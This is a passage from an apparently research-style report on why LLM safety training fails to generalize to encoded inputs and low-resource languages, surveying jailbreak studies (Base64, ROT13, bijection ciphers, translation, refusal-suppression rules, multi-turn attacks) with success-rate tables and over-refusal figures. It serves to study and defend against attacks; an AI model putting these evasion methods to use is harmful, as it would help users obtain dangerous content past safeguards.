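Unplanned formats enter the training data in the same way. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found no natural language in 34 of the 1,200 lines they read, only strings of symbols and other debris. A language filter may remove a page full of such material, but it will usually keep an English page with an encoded string in the middle. Developers also include code on purpose, and code often contains Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If a tutorial shows text next to its encoded form, a model could learn to decode from the pair, much as it could learn to translate from a sentence next to its translation. This is an analogy with the PaLM findings, and neither study tested it.

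Briakou and colleagues show that a model can learn an unplanned format for a task. Researchers usually asked PaLM to translate by labelling the text with the English names of the languages, such as "French:". The training data also contained translations labelled with each language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". When the researchers switched to those labels, the quality of translations out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on a 100-point scale, mainly because PaLM more often replied in the right language. Tests with the usual labels had therefore understated PaLM's ability. A low score in an unplanned language or format is weak evidence that a model can't handle it.

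Web pages are harder to sort by subject than by language, because a page can cover several subjects and people disagree about where one ends. Ettinger and colleagues used a fast classifier to divide Olmo 3's web pages into 24 subjects. It was correct on 76% of 20,000 test pages. It recognized only 57.5% of the pages with adult content, so a developer who used it to remove such pages would keep more than 40% of them. The Olmo team instead used it to balance subjects, after removing known adult sites by their addresses. They also raised the share of science and software pages, which improved the model's scores but brought in whatever else those pages discuss.

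A narrow product such as the bank's customer service assistant still needs a model trained on many unplanned subjects, because one trained only on text about bank accounts would write poorly and understand little of what customers say. Transfer probably applies here too. A model that has learned general chemistry from textbooks may answer questions about a compound its training documents never mention, so removing the documents on a subject won't necessarily remove the model's ability to answer questions about it.

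## Why safety training can miss what pretraining taught

The larger Olmo 3 Think model can solve most school math problems in Estonian, despite the English filter. Would it refuse a dangerous request in Estonian as reliably as in English? There is a general argument for expecting it not to, and it applies to codes and odd formats as well as languages:

1. Pretraining gives a model ability on inputs outside its intended scope.
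2. Safety training does not reach those inputs, so the model refuses less often there.
3. The answers it gives there are good enough to help an attacker.
4. Those inputs are therefore a weak point.

Premise 1 is false for a given format if the model fails at harmless tasks in that format. For example, a model that can't name the capital of Peru in some code can't give dangerous help in that code either. This premise is the easiest to test, but one poor result doesn't prove inability, as with PaLM's translations.

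Premise 2 is false if a model that has seen no safety examples in the new format still refuses about as often in it as in plain English. Outsiders can rarely check this on a commercial model, because they don't know what its safety data contains. A high refusal rate could mean that refusals carried over from English, or that the developer had already included the format in safety training.

Premise 3 is false if the answers are too garbled, vague or wrong to use. Even if all three premises hold, showing that off-scope data is to blame requires a fourth premise, that the model would lack the ability if the developer had left the data out.

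### Two ways for safety training to fail

The argument goes back to 2023, when Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to predict text and follow instructions and its training to refuse. For example, a user can add style rules that forbid the usual ways of declining. GPT-4 complied with 25% of harmful prompts that came with such rules, and with none when the researchers reversed the rules.

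The second explanation is mismatched generalization, where a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. The main example was Base64, which a large model probably learns to read during pretraining, while its safety training probably includes few harmful requests written in it. The researchers could not confirm this because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their training data.

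The researchers tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each prompt unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful prompts, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers already knew about requests like these. The researchers labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. For GPT-4 and Claude, they then tried the three best methods on 317 more prompts, which they did not look at until they had collected the responses.

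At least one method worked on every one of the 32 prompts for each model. On the 317 prompts, at least one of the three worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% of the time on Claude. The results for Base64 are the most relevant to off-scope data:

| Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied with the same prompts in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | 3% |
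| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least capable of the three models and by far the safest when requests were encoded in Base64, because it mostly couldn't read them. It also failed on a harmless control prompt. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and complied with about a third of them. This comparison is the best early evidence for premises 1 and 2 together, since the vulnerability appeared along with the ability to read Base64.

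The Base64 result is weaker evidence than it first appears. GPT-4 refused the other two thirds of the prompts, so its safety training did generalize to Base64 to a considerable extent. The sample is also small, with 34% amounting to only 11 prompts. In addition, the test asked for the answer in Base64. When the researchers encoded only the question, GPT-4 complied with three prompts, compared with one in plain English. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening words of an answer influence whether the model goes on to refuse, and some attacks based on competing objectives exploit the same effect. Their leading example of mismatched generalization may therefore work partly through competing objectives.

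### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models grew larger, because each new generation can process more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them. Their example was ROT13, a code that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4's responses to requests in ROT13 were unclear 62% of the time, and they guessed that GPT-5 might follow such requests reliably.

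"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that developers may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and few human reviewers can judge an encoded answer without help.

Huang, Li and Tang tested this idea in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024). They used randomly generated codes that the model had to learn during the conversation. They protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three guards, each a chat model instructed to look for unsafe content. A guard based on the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the attack success rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. One based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack, but only because it blocked almost everything, including 96% of harmless requests. A guard based on Claude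 3.5 Sonnet itself blocked no harmless requests but lowered the success rate by only 10 points.

The last guard was as capable as its target and still missed most of the attacks. A guard must be able to read a code to spot harm in it, but that is clearly not enough. A classifier trained for the job may do much better. Daniel Zhu, Zihan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on codes, for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The company's deployed classifiers caught nearly all attempts using most of these jailbreaks.

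The claim that scale widens the gap also needs qualifying. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. More capable targets were harder to break, and success depended on the difference in capability between attacker and target. Four early Llama models were more robust than expected for their capability. If the trend continues, a human attacker of fixed skill should succeed less often as models become more capable.

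Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern, where one popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 50% with GPT-4. A more capable model is harder to persuade, but it can also read more codes and languages. Translating or encoding a request takes no persuasive skill, and an attacker can use software to do it however capable the target is. Scale therefore makes premise 1 true of more inputs, but whether it makes a model less safe overall depends on how much its refusals also improve.

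### Do newer models still fail?

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that several recent commercial models, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, could follow unfamiliar codes and then comply with harmful requests. Older models had produced gibberish. Wei and colleagues had predicted roughly this development.

In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng, Long and colleagues (2024) used language games to look for places where safety training fails to generalize. These games distort ordinary speech by a fixed rule, as Pig Latin does. The study appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, but its first version dates from November 2024, so its original tests are evidence about models from 2024, not those on sale in 2026.

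*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 100 harmful requests without using code or a foreign language. Each request appeared in a very long prompt, either stated outright or broken into fragments that the model had to put together. GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, responded safely in 92% of cases when the request was explicit. When the request was fragmented, the model could still work out what the user wanted but was less likely to refuse, and its rate of safe responses fell to between 51% and 65%, depending on the kind of reasoning involved.

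These results support premise 2, but they don't implicate off-scope data, because most developers support long English documents. The random codes in Huang and colleagues' study are stronger evidence against off-scope data as the source, since the researchers had just made them up and no web page could have taught them to the model. The model learned each code from the prompt, using general skill with text. It might still be able to do this if a developer removed every encoded string from the pretraining data. For such inputs, the further premise about the source of the ability is false. That premise is more plausible for languages, because a prompt can't hold all of Swahili, though a capable model can learn something about a language from a prompt.

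Reasoning might eventually weaken premise 2. A reasoning model can restate a coded or foreign request in plain English before deciding whether to answer, which turns the request into the kind of text its safety training covered. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to encourage this, in which OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and trains them to think about those rules before they answer. If a model applies the rules to what a request means, the request's wording and format should matter less. The GPT-oss-20b results show that reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because that model had to reason to understand the request at all.

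Evidence on how far good behaviour generalizes is mixed, even within OpenAI's own research. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that training a model to show beneficial traits improved its behaviour in seemingly unrelated situations and made it harder to steer towards harm with adversarial prompts. This counts against a strong version of premise 2, in which safety training works only on inputs similar to its training examples.

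Another post, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, suggests the opposite. It examines an extra stage of training on documents that portray AI behaving well or badly. The choice of documents affected behaviour in tests close to the training data, but the difference disappeared as the tests became less similar to that data. Both kinds of document led to similar scores in conversations, and neither had a noticeable effect when the model acted as an agent. Neither post reports tests of foreign languages or codes, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the type of safety training matters as well as the number of formats it covers.

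### Whether the answers are useful

Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. If jailbreaks made models much less competent, the danger would be small even if premises 1 and 2 held. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, although they thought the answers often seemed informative.

Zhu and colleagues measured this loss by applying their 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, most of them in biology, and comparing each model's accuracy with its usual score. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, which would reduce a score of 60 to about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, which would reduce a score of 80 to about 74.

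Much of the difference came from how well the models could read the codes. In transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The models also lost more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall and 21.8% on the one that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume jailbreaks will make a model much less capable.

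That advice applies to strong models and to codes. The loss could be far greater in a language the model barely knows. For example, Olmo 3 7B Instruct failed most of the math problems in Marathi, and instructions it wrote in Marathi for something dangerous would probably be just as unreliable.

### Where the risk should be greatest

Putting the premises together gives a prediction. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with for some kind of input, and *q* the average quality of those answers, from 0 for useless to 1 for as good as an expert's. A simple measure of risk is

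$$\text{risk} = c \times q$$

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Language of the request | Compliance (*c*) | Answer quality (*q*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| A medium-resource language | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A very rare language | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The model could answer harmful requests very well in English, but it almost always refuses. In the very rare language it usually complies, but its answers are nearly useless. The risk is highest in the medium-resource language, at about 23 times the figure for English. Someone who measured only compliance would have rated the very rare language as the riskiest and might have focused safety work there.

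The riskiest language can change when the model or its safety training changes. If a new version of the model writes much better in the very rare language, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, the risk there rises to 0.30 and overtakes the risk in the medium-resource language. Extending safety training to the medium-resource language could also make the very rare language the riskiest. If the training cut compliance in the medium-resource language from 0.3 to 0.02, the risk there would fall to 0.014. A developer who fixes one language should therefore measure the others again, particularly after a change of model.

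Huang and colleagues found good evidence of such a peak using codes whose difficulty they could adjust. With the easiest codes, smaller models decoded the request and usually refused it. As the codes became harder, refusals fell towards zero and the attack success rate rose. With the hardest codes, the models produced nonsense and the success rate fell to zero. Within a model family, the more capable model had the higher peak. Google's Gemini models did not follow the pattern, since attacks on them kept improving as the codes became easier. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports a decline past the peak in reasoning models, with success dropping once the encoding became too complex for the model to recover the request.

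For languages, the peak is still a prediction. GPT-4 rarely refused requests in Hmong, but its responses were usually unclear, as expected for a language on the far side of the peak. However, few translation studies grade the quality of the answers, and without a value for *q*, researchers cannot locate the peak.

### Other explanations for the same failures

Jailbreaks also succeed on inputs that safety training should cover well. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated many ordinary English questions related to a harmful one that the models refused. They did not design the questions to trick the models, but the approach had a success rate of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5.

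Addepalli and colleagues picture the possible inputs as nested regions. The safety training examples usually occupy a small region inside the pretraining data, which lies inside the region of all meaningful text, which lies inside the region of all text, including gibberish. Most ordinary English is also outside the smallest region, so *T* ∖ *S* contains a great deal of text that is neither foreign nor encoded. Mismatched generalization can therefore occur without off-scope data, and a developer who removed every foreign word from the training data would still have this problem.

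Competing objectives don't depend on data outside the model's scope either, and Wei and colleagues doubted that scale would remove them. Safety training usually penalizes a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, as β does in the DPO formula, which creates some trade-off between refusing and writing likely text. Developers can train against particular tricks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt in the study, possibly because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role play, but other jailbreak methods still worked on it.

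Huang and colleagues favour a third explanation for their results, which they call computational overload. Decoding a message, working out an answer, encoding that answer and judging whether the request is harmful all draw on the same limited computation. A hard enough code makes the model worse at all of these tasks, including judging harm. As evidence, they found that scores on a general knowledge test fell steadily as the codes became harder.

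Overload and mismatched generalization lead to different predictions. If failures come from missing safety examples, adding refusals in the new format should fix them. If they come from overload, making the model more fluent in the format should help more than adding examples. Failures from overload should also be rare in a language the model reads with ease, even if the safety data contains none of it. Danish would be a good test for a large model. The two causes can operate together, and they would be hard to separate in a rare language, where the model lacks both fluency and safety examples.

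*RAPO* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a mathematical model of a related idea, dilution. It treats a prompt as a blend of one harmful concept and *k* harmless ones, such as the details of a role-play scene. If the harmful concept alone produces a safety signal of δ, the blend produces

$$\frac{\delta}{k+1}$$

With four harmless concepts, the signal is a fifth as strong. The model refuses only if the signal reaches a threshold, which the proof sets at δ, so adding even one harmless concept should always prevent a refusal. This prediction is too strong, since GPT-4 refused half of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues placed among unrelated ones. The general idea may still be right for long, elaborate prompts, but it does little to explain translation, which changes the language of a request without adding anything.

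The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* interprets jailbreaks as a sign that models learn a narrow substitute for the intended rule. A model that had learned "don't help people cause serious harm" would apply that rule in any language, while one that had learned to refuse text resembling its training examples would fail on unfamiliar text, even when it understood that the request was harmful. This explanation resembles mismatched generalization but adds a claim about what the model learned.

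One commenter on the post argued instead that some prompts make the model take on a different character, which never had the assistant's values, and that other prompts deceive it with a false story. These explanations fit role play and invented excuses. But a request that is only translated into another language contains no new character and no lie, so the narrow rule is the more natural explanation there.

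### Chance in the pretraining run

Luck may partly explain why a given jailbreak works, though all of these explanations assume a systematic reason. Pretraining starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters.

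Chang and colleagues used small models, with 1 billion parameters each, that another project had pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe specifies which sources to use and how to filter them and remove duplicates. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different random seeds. The researchers gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the failure rates matched, prompt by prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

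| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, in different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Even repeating a run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in how the hardware performs calculations add up over a long run. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run on the same data only 27% of the time.

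A single jailbreak that works on a single model is poor evidence about that model's training data. If a prompt in Zulu jailbreaks one model but not another, the difference might come from chance rather than from their training data.

The study weakens the general argument much less, because that argument is about how often a model fails on a whole class of input, not which individual prompts succeed. The data mattered more on that measure, with the recipe accounting for 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The 49% estimate is uncertain (95% interval 12% to 70%), and the recipes' average failure rates typically differed by only a few percentage points. Even models that shared neither data nor run had a correlation of 0.779. They tended to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest templates,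 so most of the pattern was not due to chance.

Chang and colleagues also did not set out to study off-scope data. Their recipes differed in many ways, and they did not vary the amount of foreign-language or encoded text on its own. Their prompts came from general safety benchmarks. If one recipe had contained ten times as much Swahili as another, a test without Swahili requests would probably have missed the effect. Models of this size may also be too weak to use much of what they see in rare languages, in which case premise 1 would fail regardless of safety training.

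A direct test would pretrain several models with a particular kind of off-scope data and several without it, give them all identical safety training and compare their failure rates on that kind of input. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single model's failure rate, used as an estimate for its training recipe, had a standard error of 3.44 points, so the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. If a developer removed Swahili from the data, trained one new model and saw failures fall by 4 points, the drop could easily be due to chance.

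## Whether unplanned languages make models easier to jailbreak

Two 2023 studies found that translating a harmful request could be enough to jailbreak the best models of the time. Yong and colleagues reported that 79% of their requests got past GPT-4's safeguards in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English.

Much of that 79% comes from having four attempts instead of one. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of the requests in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 29% in Hmong. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, trying only those three would have worked on 81% of requests.

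Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even without a deliberate jailbreak attempt. For ChatGPT, the rates were about 15% and 4%, respectively.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried and failed to reproduce the 43% figure for Scots Gaelic. In the example they published, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answer was too vague to help anyone. Yong and colleagues had counted any engagement as a success, so they measured how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, not how much help it gave. Souly and colleagues then designed a scoring rule that also grades how useful the answer is. Their result shows that the 2023 percentages overstate the danger, though not that GPT-4 was safe in Scots Gaelic.

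### Plain translation on newer commercial models

Marx and Dunaiski's test is the most direct follow-up. It used the 47 requests from Deng and colleagues' MultiJail set that were nearly unchanged after being machine-translated and then translated back into English. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 17.4% of them in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili, and was the only model to exceed 10%. Every model had its lowest rate in English.

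Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the harmful response rate of 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, and conclude that developers have improved their safeguards. But the 83.49% comes from a test in which Deng and colleagues added a malicious instruction to every request, and in that test the rate was 72% even in English. When they sent the translated requests alone, as Marx and Dunaiski did, the rate in Swahili was about 8%. On these figures, plain translation into Swahili never worked very well on this set of requests, and the apparent drop from 83% comes mostly from the difference in method.

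With only 47 requests, each answer accounts for about two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of five points between English and Zulu. The paper dates from May 2026, but all seven models it tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 mini, came out in 2024 or early 2025.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) provides better evidence of improvement. The study covered six models and ten languages and used AdvBench, the same 520 requests that Yong and colleagues had translated. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of them in every language. In Bengali, which both studies tested, the rate was about 13% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.77% for GPT-4o. Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe answers, whereas Yong and colleagues counted all engagement with the requests, but this is unlikely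 to explain the whole difference.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 200 plain requests from HarmBench, another standard set, in six of the ten languages.

| Model | English | German | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
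| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

Language made little difference for the two commercial models, and English was among Claude's worst languages. Llama 3.1 8B was about nine times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Bengali as in English. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers and checked its labels against those of native speakers in every language except Swahili, because they had not found a Swahili annotator.

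*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested the newest commercial models in these comparisons. This safety benchmark covers 335 kinds of risk in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scores a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 across all four languages. But the companies' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached the models, so the scores do not measure how the models would have responded. They show that a filter in front of a model can work equally well in four widely used languages. The benchmark did not test how many harmless requests the same filters would block, and it included no low-resource language.

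Twelve other models did receive the prompts. Adding the other languages lowered their scores by an average of 0.03, with the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures understate the effect, because the four-language score includes English. If *E* is the English score and *A* the score for all four languages in equal parts, the average for the other three is

$$\frac{4A - E}{3}$$

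Including the other languages lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score by 0.16, to 0.49, but slightly raised the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's two models. The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Across all four languages, the twelve models' scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Translation combined with other attacks

An attacker can combine translation with other jailbreak methods. Atil and colleagues also translated two published methods. One rewrites a request as a logical formula, and the other adds rules that forbid the usual ways of refusing, along with a string of text chosen to make the model agree.

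On the HarmBench requests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the rule-based attack completely in English, but gave unsafe answers 47.5% of the time in Swahili, 45.0% in Chinese and 44.0% in Turkish. With plain requests, its rate of unsafe answers did not exceed 6% in any of these languages. Under the same attack, GPT-4o's rate rose from 15.0% in English to 82.0% in Bengali. A model can therefore refuse plain requests equally well in every language and still have learned to resist a particular attack mainly in English. The problem also affects widely used languages, since Chinese and German (30.5%) were among Claude's weaker ones.

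The order was often reversed for the open-weight models. The rule-based attack worked on Qwen2.5 14B for 99.5% of requests in English and 71.0% in Telugu. Once an attack gets past a model's refusals in every language, how well the model knows the language may become the main limit on harmful answers.

Marx and Dunaiski found something similar in long conversations. They translated 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards a harmful answer. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded in 52.7% to 83.6% of cases in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Attacks in Zulu and Xhosa succeeded less often but produced more irrelevant or garbled responses. The conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, which biases the comparison towards higher success rates in English.

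The researchers then had people conduct the conversations, correcting the machine translation of the opening message and adapting to the model's replies:

| Language | Automated attack (%) | Human attacker (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

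Human attackers gained 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve, and less in Zulu and Xhosa. This casts doubt on Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. Most of the improvement could instead come from attackers adapting to the model's replies. Either way, human attackers did not do clearly better in any of the four African languages than in English, so a skilled attacker who can hold a conversation gains little from switching language.

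### Testing 60 languages

MSafeTemp, a test set from October 2026, covers many more languages and allows closer comparisons. Its developers, whose safety training experiments appear in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started with the 200 plain English requests from HarmBench. A language model replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. The same model could then translate the harmless templates without refusing. The model also wrote two paraphrases of each template in every language.

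The researchers then had the model fill the gaps in three ways:

- **Translated variants** contain generic harmful terms in the target language, with up to five sets of terms for each template.
- **Localized variants** refer to real groups, events or institutions from the culture concerned. The model could also reword the request around them.
- **Harmless variants** keep the form of the request but make it safe. For example, a question about getting a weapon through airport security might become one about baby food.

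Another model checked the translations and the finished variants for language quality, coherence and harmfulness. The finished set has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, with about 2,900 translated requests per language. Another test, in 44 languages, uses 500 requests from WildGuardMix, where nearly all the harmful prompts already contain a jailbreak trick such as role play.

OpenAI's GPT-oss-safeguard-120b judged the responses. The table shows the HarmBench results in percent. "English template" means English prompts made by the same process as the translations.

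| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localized | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
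| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Olmo 3.1 32B, the English-focused model, has by far the clearest gap between English and translated requests. It refused all 200 original requests in English, but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated ones (95% interval 12.2% to 15.2%). It would have been rated among the safest models in the table if tested only in English, although it was the least safe in translation. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, has a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen3.5 27B gave almost no unsafe answers in any language.

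Llama 3.3 70B had a higher unsafe response rate in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Only part of that difference comes from language, because rewriting the requests within English had already lowered the rate to 8.0%, which accounts for 5 of the 7.7 points. The remaining difference seems real, since Llama also did worse in English on the WildGuard templates (11.9%, compared with 5.6% in translation).

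The WildGuard results otherwise support the HarmBench ones. Translation raised Olmo's rate from 2.8% on the original prompts to 10.7%, and Apertus 70B's from 3.2% to 14.2%. Gemma 4 had no gap for plain requests, but its rate rose from 0.8% to 3.2% here. Like Claude Sonnet 4, it may have learned to resist tricks better in English than in other languages.

The harmless variants help separate good judgment from a general tendency to refuse. GPT-oss-20b was very hard to jailbreak but refused almost a third of the harmless HarmBench requests. Qwen3.5 27B had low rates of both jailbreaks and over-refusal on HarmBench, but it refused 17.0% of harmless requests on the WildGuard test. These over-refusal figures are probably too high. People with experience in AI safety reviewed a sample of the supposedly harmless prompts and agreed with the label in only 65% of 300 judgments. They often disagreed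 because a softened version still seemed harmful.

Using local references lowered the attack success rate for most models and did not raise it overall. In a smaller experiment in twelve languages, the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the terms in the gaps. Local and generic terms succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the successful requests were common to both. In one German example, a smaller Olmo model refused five versions of a request to organize harassment but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and a group it targets, a failure that translating an English test set would not have found.

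Repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed, as they did for Yong and colleagues. Each original request has about 870 variants across the languages, templates and terms. For every request, at least one variant worked on each of Olmo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B. The average success rate on Qwen3.5 27B was only 0.4%, but the model gave an unsafe answer to at least one variant of 42.5% of the requests.

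### How far to trust the measurements

MSafeTemp relies heavily on language models. The researchers had two other models rejudge 5,000 of the responses. Their agreement with the original judge on unsafe answers was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.40 and 0.46), mainly because the original judge was stricter and also counted partial or ambiguous help as unsafe. Agreement was higher for English (0.53 and 0.59) than for low-resource languages (0.31 and 0.42). In most comparisons, the other judges still found translated attacks more successful than English ones, but the exact rates in low-resource languages are less reliable.

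Reviewers gave the translated prompts an average naturalness score of 4.43 out of 5, but they checked only eleven languages, none of them African or South Asian, so no human reviewer confirmed that the Yoruba or Nepali prompts read naturally.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B can be checked against those of Atil and colleagues, who tested it on the same 200 underlying requests. Its rate of unsafe answers in Bengali was 54.0% in their study and 30.8% with MSafeTemp, compared with 42.5% and 30.7% in Korean, and 19.0% and 10.3% in Arabic. The studies used different prompts and judges, so the discrepancy does not mean that either set of numbers is wrong. In both studies, the model was less safe in all three languages than in English, but the size of the gap differed.

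They also give different impressions of the larger Llama models. In English, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same rate on the original requests, 13.5% and 13.0%. In Bengali, Atil and colleagues measured 38.0% for Llama 3.1, while MSafeTemp gives 14.0% for Llama 3.3. Meta may have improved the model's safety in other languages between the two versions, or the difference may come from the tests. Llama 3.3's unusual weakness in English is therefore less certain than Olmo's weakness in other languages.

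### Looking for the predicted peak

If the general argument is right, the risk should be greatest in languages that a model knows well enough to be useful but in which it has not learned to refuse. The MSafeTemp results for individual languages partly test this. They measure how often the judge found unsafe help in an answer, which excludes gibberish, but the judge did not grade how accurate or useful the answer was.

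The table gives results for Olmo 3.1 32B in ten languages, chosen to show the range. The WildGuard column excludes broken responses such as endless repetition.

| Language | Unsafe answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmless HarmBench requests refused (%) | Unsafe answers, WildGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| French | 2.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Chinese | 3.0 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Czech | 11.5 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
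| Korean | 15.4 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Greek | 24.4 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Bengali | 25.1 | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| Albanian | 25.8 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| Yoruba | 16.8 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Amharic | 7.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

This looks like the predicted peak. In English, French and Chinese, Olmo often refuses requests, including harmless ones. In Greek, Bengali and Albanian, it rarely refuses harmless requests and gives the most unsafe answers. It gives far fewer unsafe answers in Amharic, probably because it can't produce much harmful content in that language. Strong refusals are an unlikely explanation, since it refuses almost no harmless requests in Amharic.

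Two of Olmo's results do not fit this pattern. Its highest rate on WildGuard was in Swahili, at 19.1%, and its HarmBench rate in Hausa was 21.8%, although both are low-resource languages. Poor translations and the judge's lower reliability in rare languages could also explain some of the decline in Amharic.

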